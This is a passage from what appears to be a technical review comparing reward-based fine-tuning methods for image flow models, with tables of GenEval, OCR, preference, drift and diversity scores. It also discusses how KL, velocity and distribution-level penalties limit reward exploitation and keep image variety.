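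The table compares the method with others on both tasks, using each task's own score and two preference scores. Flow-GRPO adapts GRPO to flow models. AWM and DiffusionNFT are faster methods that train on finished images mixed with fresh noise.

| Method | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | OCR | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.34 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.87 |
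| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.16 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 21.79 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.95 | 22.37 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 22.44 | 0.95 |
| AWM, unguided | 0.91 | 21.76 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 20.82 | −0.64 |
| AWM, guided | 0.86 | 22.12 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 22.36 | 0.96 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 22.07 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 20.53 | −0.81 |
| Centered Reward Distillation | 0.93 | 22.48 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 22.40 | 0.87 |

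The two Flow-GRPO rows are some of the best evidence for an ordinary KL penalty. The penalised model reached the same GenEval score as the unpenalised one and had much better preference scores. Gao et al. found no comparable benefit in language models.

Centered Reward Distillation avoided the severe reward exploitation seen in the other fast methods. The difference may be larger than the table shows, because Zhu and colleagues took AWM and DiffusionNFT from early checkpoints, before their reward hacking was at its worst. But the new method was no better than penalised Flow-GRPO on the OCR task, so its main advantage there is faster training.

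It is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the guided anchor. The paper tests the anchor with training-reward curves and sample images, but has no table comparing the same method's quality scores with guided and unguided anchors. A larger penalty slowed training and generally gave better-looking images. Adding the new penalty to DiffusionNFT reduced blank white backgrounds while keeping the GenEval score high. The AWM rows show that guidance matters a great deal, but they compare training with and without guidance, not guided and unguided anchors.

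In theory, changing the anchor also changes the optimum, which is now the guided model's unknown distribution tilted by the reward. The trained model evidently didn't learn the guidance completely, because adding a little more at sampling time further improved its preference scores.

### Penalising the distribution of images

The velocity penalty controls the distribution of images only indirectly, so Passaro and colleagues add a penalty on the distribution itself. They keep the velocity penalty for stability and to limit drift.

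A distribution-level penalty depends on all the images together, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each image. For a penalty R(p), an image's score is minus the rate at which R(p) would change if the model produced that image slightly more often. The team multiplies this score by a weight λ and adds it to the image's normalised reward, so the rest of the training code stays the same.

Their main version uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions through the distances between their samples. The extra score for image x is

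(average distance from x to the current model's images) − (average distance from x to the base model's images)

Suppose the base model draws zebras facing left half the time and right half the time, and the distance between two images is 1 if the zebras face opposite ways and 0 otherwise. If the fine-tuned model draws 90% of its zebras facing left, each left-facing zebra scores 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and each right-facing zebra scores 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. The scores return to zero when the model again draws half its zebras facing each way.

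A second version compares the mean and covariance of image features (the Fréchet distance), and a third rewards images only for differing from one another, according to the perceptual model DreamSim. In each case, the optimum of the combined objective satisfies

p(x) = p0(x) exp([r(x) + λ s(x; p)]/β) / Z

where s is the extra score. This is a tilt by a modified reward, and s depends on p, so the formula defines the optimum only implicitly. It isn't p* unless λ is zero.

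The new penalty is better at preserving variety than at stopping rare exploits. In the zebra example, it equals the square of the change in the share of left-facing images. By the same formula, if an exploit at distance 1 from all other images rises from one in a million to 1%, the penalty increases by only 0.0001. The KL divergence for the same change is about 0.08 nats, so it makes sense to keep a KL-style penalty too.

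The experiments measure drift as the Fréchet distance between 64 images from the fine-tuned model and 64 from the base model for the same prompt. Diversity is the average DreamSim distance between images for a prompt. Since exploitation worsens during training, the team compares models at the first checkpoint where each reaches a given proxy score. The baseline is RAM, another fast method with a velocity penalty. The table shows averages over three runs. For RAM, it uses the β that gave the least drift among the values that reached the threshold score.

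| Method | Drift at GenEval 0.96 | Diversity | Drift at OCR 0.96 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM, velocity penalty only | 120 | 0.174 | 137 | 0.192 |
| With maximum mean discrepancy | 111 | 0.196 | 125 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet distance | 112 | 0.193 | 121 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim diversity | 114 | 0.225 | 136 | 0.224 |

All three versions improved on RAM but took 3% to 9% more time per step. The DreamSim diversity version produced the most variety, and the other two, which also pull images toward the base model's, mostly drifted less. The measure of diversity uses a different part of DreamSim from the one in the reward, so the improvement doesn't come from training on the test. Even so, the most varied model on GenEval kept only three-quarters of the base model's diversity. PickScore and ImageReward scores stayed about the same as RAM's, so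 the extra penalty preserved variety without making individual images better.

The velocity penalty also helped on its own. On the OCR task, raising RAM's β from 2 to 5 reduced drift from 219 to 137 and raised diversity from 0.128 to 0.192 at the same proxy score, but training took roughly twice as long. At β = 6, RAM no longer reached a score of 0.96 in every run. On GenEval, RAM reached 0.96 only at β = 2, so a stronger velocity penalty could not have matched the new method there.

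### Independent quality and distance from p*

All four studies rely on automatic scores for their main results, but some of these scores are more independent of training than others. Zhu and colleagues did not train on any of their preference scores in the GenEval and OCR runs. In *GARDO*, PickScore, HPSv3 and ClipScore are independent, but ImageReward and the aesthetic score help determine which images are penalised. Deng and colleagues had an independent check only in the aesthetic experiment. Passaro's team mainly measured drift and diversity, which can reveal collapse but not whether people would like the images. Preference models may also share mistakes, since they learn from similar kinds of human choices. Scores are also hard to compare between papers, since the same base model has an aesthetic score of 5.07 in one and 5.39 in another.

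None of the four studies reports how close its models came to p*. Drift is distance from the base model, and p* is also some distance from the base model, so a model that drifted less may be closer to p* or further from it. PRDP's loss would reach zero only at the tilted distribution over paths, but the paper reports rewards, not how low the loss got.

For samplers that add noise, a developer could adapt the formula for a language model's distance from p* by replacing the KL divergence between final samples with the path KL. This would give an upper bound on the distance, but log Z is as hard to estimate for images as for text.

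The published numbers suggest that at least one penalised run was far from p*. In the GRPO run with β = 0.01, the tilt multiplies the odds of an image that scores 1 over one that scores 0 by e¹⁰⁰. The tilted distribution would therefore get right almost every prompt that the base model ever gets right, yet the run scored only 0.81 after 2,000 steps. Value function bias may explain part of the gap, but training was probably also incomplete. The run's good preference scores may therefore be due more to stopping early than to the safety of p*.
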